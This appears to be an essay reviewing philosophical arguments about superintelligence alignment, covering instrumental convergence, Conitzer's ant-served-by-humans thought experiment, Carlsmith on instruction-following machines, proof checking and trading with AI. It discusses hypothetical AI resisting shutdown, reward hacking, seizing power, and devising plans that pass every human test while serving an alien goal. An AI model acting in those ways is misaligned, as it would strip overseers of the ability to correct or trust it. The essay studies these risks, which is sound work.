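To see where the preference for more choices comes from, suppose someone offers Sia five prizes, one each day. She can take the day's prize, which ends the game, or wait for the next. Since her desires are random, the first prize is her favourite only one time in five, so she will usually wait.

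Gallow then changes the game to Russian roulette. Each day, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or pull the trigger and face a 1/6 chance of death. If she lives, she gets the same choice again. Pulling the trigger can lead to more choices later than the safe option can, so if Sia commits to a plan in advance, she is much more likely to play than to stop. A preference for keeping options open can therefore conflict with self-preservation.

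Tarsney and Gallow disagree partly because Tarsney assumes that agents care only about the final outcome, while Gallow allows that they may also care about how they get there. Gallow says that if Sia most wants to calculate digits of pi, we shouldn't assume she would pause to turn people into raw materials.

That depends on what she wants from pi. Suppose she could spend a year building processors that would double her speed. If she wants as many digits as possible, she should accept, because she will catch up after two years and be ahead from then on. If she wants to be calculating at every moment, she should refuse. Gallow has a similar example of a machine that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or enhancing its intelligence would delay the milk.

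Gallow is right that instrumental convergence doesn't follow from having goals. But the random desires he considers would hardly ever amount to wanting more and more of one thing, as the paperclip maker does, and extra resources are most useful for goals like that. His result is reassuring about an agent picked at random from all possible agents, but nobody will build a machine that way. He concludes that people need to study what desires future systems are likely to have.

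Thorstad has a further objection to arguments that count possible goals. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a theorem that they took to show that most agents would avoid shutdown, roughly because shutdown is a single state that leads nowhere else, while staying on leads to many. Thorstad suggests replacing the off switch with "Dreamland", a huge network of harmless states where an agent can only count sheep and can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same theorem implies that most agents would tend to go there, and the danger would be easy to remove. But if a clever agent would see that all those states were much the same as being off, counting states is a poor way to predict its behavior. Either way, the theorem gives less reason to fear resistance than it seemed to. The plainer argument still applies to a machine calculating pi, because it would produce no digits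 in Dreamland.

### Humans who serve ants

Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think people have to predict a machine's actions in order to choose its goals. They reject the opposite view, that people who could choose its goals might not need to predict its actions, just as they know AlphaGo is trying to win without knowing its next move. Suppose engineers train a robot to find a red square in a maze. It may have learned to look for the square, or it may have learned to seek red floors, in which case it will paint the ground red if given paint. To find out which goal they had given it, the engineers would have to predict what it would do outside the maze.

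Conitzer, in *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, sets that difficulty aside. He supposes that people can make a superintelligence follow any instructions they like, and asks what they should tell it. The machine would have options that no human could think of, so no human can give an example of one. Conitzer therefore imagines that ants have somehow made humans serve them, and writes short memoirs by seven of these humans.

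In the first case, the humans do jobs that ants understand, such as building bridges and spearing anteaters. When the ants begin to die of a disease, the humans have no idea what to do, because no ant had ever asked for medical research and the humans were content with their tasks. The same might happen if people gave a superintelligence a list of useful jobs.

The humans in the second memoir may do as they like, but they get their satisfaction from killing anteaters. They cover much of the land with anteater farms, drop the animals beside ant colonies, and spear them, sometimes too late. AI researchers call this reward hacking: earning a reward without doing what it was meant to encourage. Readers of the usual stories about paperclips can see what the designers should have expected, but the ants could not have expected anteater farms, and nobody could explain the farms to them afterwards.

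Restrictions could prevent this, and each of the next three memoirs describes a different one. In one, humans may study the world but must go on acting as they always have, so they identify the fungus that is killing the ants and do nothing about it. A machine that learned its job by copying demonstrations might behave the same way. In another, humans may only pass on information, like a machine that only answers questions. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infection to them. In the fifth memoir, humans may act on what they know as long as the ants would recognise the action. They can lead infected ants away from the colonies, but the rule that forbids anteater farms also forbids an antifungal, and many colonies collapse.

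The sixth approach is to put a few sacred things off limits and leave the humans free to change everything else. The humans may not alter the ant hill, but they fill Mars and other planets with scientists who work to protect the ants from new diseases, meteorites and volcanoes. This keeps the ants safe. They don't know what a planet is, and they can never live on another one, even if they would have liked to, because that would require a slightly different ant hill. Conitzer thinks some people might accept a similar arrangement for themselves, though it would devote the whole universe to guarding one species.

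In the last memoir, the humans try to give the ants what they would want if they understood what humans understand. A "Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences" has decided that some ants would like to travel at nearly the speed of light, so that they could watch other colonies develop faster. Its members disagreed, but an engineer is already working on the spaceship. There may be no right answer, since an ant that understood relativity would hardly be an ant. If the Council instead maximised the ants' pleasure, it would be imposing its own idea of what is good for them. The same doubt applies to Yudkowsky's proposal, which Bostrom discusses, that a machine should do what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were.

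### How much language helps

Conitzer suspects that many researchers who work on these approaches have a smaller gap in mind, even when they talk about superintelligence. They may be imagining a machine that understands every subject about as well as the best human specialist could after a lifetime of study, so that people could still follow its reasoning with enough time and help, or one that is far superior in speed or engineering but not in everything. Such machines could still cause a catastrophe, and the usual methods might work on them, so Conitzer doesn't conclude that these researchers are wasting their time. He asks only that they be clear about which kind of machine they mean.

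The analogy also exaggerates our difficulties, because people, unlike ants, have language. The ants in the first memoir could ask only for particular jobs. A medieval mayor who had never heard of bacteria could ask a visiting doctor to stop the townspeople dying of plague, and that request would cover antibiotics. He could also ask what the pills were for, tell the doctor to stop, and complain if he found a rat farm outside the town. So the restricted humans of the middle memoirs would be much more useful to him than they were to the ants.

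The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined a superintelligence that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so that it can test its drugs. When Thorstad asked GPT-4o about this plan, it rejected the plan because the aim was to save lives and prevent suffering. This is good evidence that a machine can understand what people mean by a careless request, but weaker evidence about what a machine would do, since the same model placed very different values on the lives of people from different countries.

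Conitzer considers the possibility that language and culture will let human understanding keep growing forever, which he finds more plausible than the idea that human brains are already close to the limit of intelligence. But he sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important, and notes that after a century people still have no good intuitive understanding of quantum physics.

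A second difficulty is that people's words may not settle the new choices a superintelligence makes possible. Suppose the mayor asks the doctor to keep the townspeople alive, and the doctor offers to copy their minds into a machine that will run for a million years. The mayor could understand the offer, at least roughly. But his request doesn't determine whether the copies would count as the townspeople, so the doctor can't settle the question by studying what he said. The mayor would be in much the same position as the ants whose preferences the Council was trying to work out.

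### Good conduct from strange motives

Carlsmith thinks it may be enough for a machine to follow instructions safely, even if its motives are strange. He contrasts this with a machine that people would trust to run the world without correction, which would need almost perfect values because it would push them to extremes. A machine that follows instructions has to refuse actions such as resisting shutdown or seizing power, but only in the situations it actually meets.

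Carlsmith suggests that picking out the actions that fit an instruction may be similar to recognising images. Image-recognition programs don't identify cats quite as people do, which is why tiny changes to a picture can fool them, but they are still reliable enough to use on photographs unlike those in their training. He imagines a machine that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout the machine's training but differs from it in some other cases. Two honest people may also disagree about unusual cases, and we don't normally conclude that one of them is dangerous. Schmonesty would lead to catastrophe only if it differed from honesty in a way that let the machine take power.

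A machine is easier to control if its rules are about its own actions rather than about results. An agent that wants to minimise the total number of lies might tell one today to prevent five tomorrow, or take over the world to stop everyone else lying. An agent that simply refuses to lie would do neither. Carlsmith compares this to the difference between recognising a cat in a photograph and producing the most catlike image possible. A slightly wrong idea of a cat is usually good enough for the first task but could produce a very odd image in the second.

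However, people also want machines that get results. Someone might tell a machine to make as much money as it can over ten years without breaking the law. It would consider an enormous number of plans, discard the illegal ones and choose the most profitable of the rest, which might be nearly as harmful as those it discarded. Carlsmith regards this problem as one of the main obstacles to his approach. The problem also weakens the comparison with photographs. Most people who photograph cats aren't trying to fool a computer, but a machine searching for the most profitable plan its rules allow will tend to choose plans that the rules should have forbidden.

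A machine with an absolute rule against lying might say almost nothing, because any remark could turn out to be false. Carlsmith therefore thinks the rules must have limited weight, which means a large enough prize might outweigh them.

Machines that could seize power must also be much more reliable than programs that label photographs. A program that mislabels one picture in 10,000 is very good. If a machine had a million opportunities to seize power and took one in 10,000 of them, it would make a hundred attempts. People could live with that if they could stop every attempt. Carlsmith therefore wants developers to limit what machines can do as well as what they are motivated to do. He is most hopeful about machines of intermediate ability, which might help people find safer ways to build their successors. With a superintelligence, people could not even list the opportunities, and they might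 lose control after one successful attempt.

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence would constantly be in situations unlike its training, just because it was more intelligent and had more options. Carlsmith answers that developers could make a machine more intelligent while it had no dangerous options, then train it further at that level before giving it any. He admits this may be hard. It also requires developers to judge whether the machine is doing its work properly, even when they couldn't do the work themselves.

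He thinks an AI's strange motives don't necessarily doom us, but he calls a future that depends on them "extremely scary" and writes that "we should be trying extremely hard not to bet on it".

### Checking what nobody could have found

People might still be able to check a superintelligence's work. Suppose it offered a proof of a theorem that mathematicians had tried and failed to prove for a century, and wrote out every step in a notation a computer could read. The mathematicians might not be able to follow the argument, but they could run it through a proof checker.

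A proof checker is a program that applies the rules of logic to a proof one step at a time and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the earlier ones. The check doesn't depend on understanding why the proof works or on the motives of whoever wrote it. A machine whose only goal was to count sand would still have to supply valid steps. Mathematicians could therefore accept the theorem before they understood the proof.

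Checking a proof doesn't show whether people asked the right question. If engineers ask for a proof that a bridge will stand and receive one that assumes there is no wind, every step may be correct and the bridge may still fall. Mathematicians can usually avoid this problem by carefully reading the statement of the theorem, which is far shorter than the proof. People can't check a practical plan in the same way, because they have neither an accurate description of everything the plan might affect nor an exact statement of what would count as a good result.

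People would usually have to try a superintelligence's plan to find out what it did. Around 1930, chemists introduced gases called chlorofluorocarbons for use in refrigerators. The gases cooled food well, didn't catch fire and were much less poisonous than the older alternatives, so they passed the obvious tests. In the 1970s, other chemists realised that the gases could destroy the ozone layer, which nobody had thought to check. The chemists who introduced the gases weren't trying to deceive anyone, but a superintelligence with an alien goal could look for plans that would pass every test people thought of and then serve that goal.

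People could instead try to check the machine itself. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum discuss a proof by Alfonseca and colleagues that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will harm people. For example, a program might run a long calculation and hurt people if the calculation ever finishes. To know whether the program is safe, you would have to know whether the calculation finishes, and no general method can determine this for every calculation. As Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out, a similar argument shows that there is no general test for whether a program will work as a calculator, yet engineers make reliable calculators. They do it by writing programs simple enough to check, but nobody knows how to make a superintelligence that simple.

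Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suspect that there is no simple way to predict whether an intelligent machine would decide to do harm. If there were, the machine could use it too, and would know its decision before thinking the matter over. They consider this impossible, because the decision depends on the thinking. But a person can be sure that he won't murder anyone tomorrow without knowing how he will decide the questions that come up. It might likewise be possible to predict that a machine would stay within certain limits, even if nobody yet knows how to do this for a mind unlike ours.

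### Why people do not trade with ants

People who couldn't control a superintelligence might still be able to trade with it. They might not need to understand its goal, because electricity and computing time would be useful whether it wanted to calculate pi or paint the moon. They could also offer labour, knowledge of local conditions, or a promise not to interfere.

The fact that people don't trade with ants doesn't show that a superintelligence would have no reason to trade with us. Grace (2023) describes the reasoning behind this common comparison, which is that ants have nothing we need, and that if they did, we could simply take it. She thinks this is broadly wrong. Ants could be useful to us, for example by cleaning the inside of a narrow pipe in return for a spoonful of sugar. We can't make that trade because nobody can explain the job to them or agree on the payment, whereas people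 can negotiate and keep promises.

Economists argue that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. Suppose that in an hour a machine can repair ten solar panels or mine 100 kilograms of ore, while a village can repair two panels or mine four kilograms. For each repair, the machine gives up 10 kilograms of ore it could have mined, while the village gives up only two. If the machine gives the villagers five kilograms per repair, they earn 10 kilograms in an hour instead of four. The machine gives up 10 kilograms for the two repairs instead of the 20 it would have lost by doing them itself.

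But this argument compares trading with leaving each other alone. If the machine took the village's land and ran a copy of itself there, it might mine another 100 kilograms an hour, compared with the 10 it saves by trading. It would be better off trading only if taking and holding the land reduced that gain by more than 90 kilograms an hour. People could reduce the gain by defending themselves, but a machine that was good enough at planning might find a way to win with few losses. Even if it made a deal instead, it would have a reason to keep its promises only while doing so served its goal.

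Laws might help deter AIs from taking the land. The economist Robin Hanson expects developers to design AIs for roles that people now fill, and expects legal and social pressures to restrain them as they restrain people. Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?*, replies that Hanson takes too much for granted, because those pressures may not protect people once AIs hold most of the hard power. A reader of his essay answers that AIs need not form a single bloc. Clever people could presumably overpower everyone else if they joined forces, but they have no common cause and never try.

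Several superintelligences with different alien goals might well want courts and contracts to protect them from one another. But they could agree on laws that left people out, much as property law protects farmers from having their hens stolen but does very little for the hens. People would be safer if the same courts protected them too.
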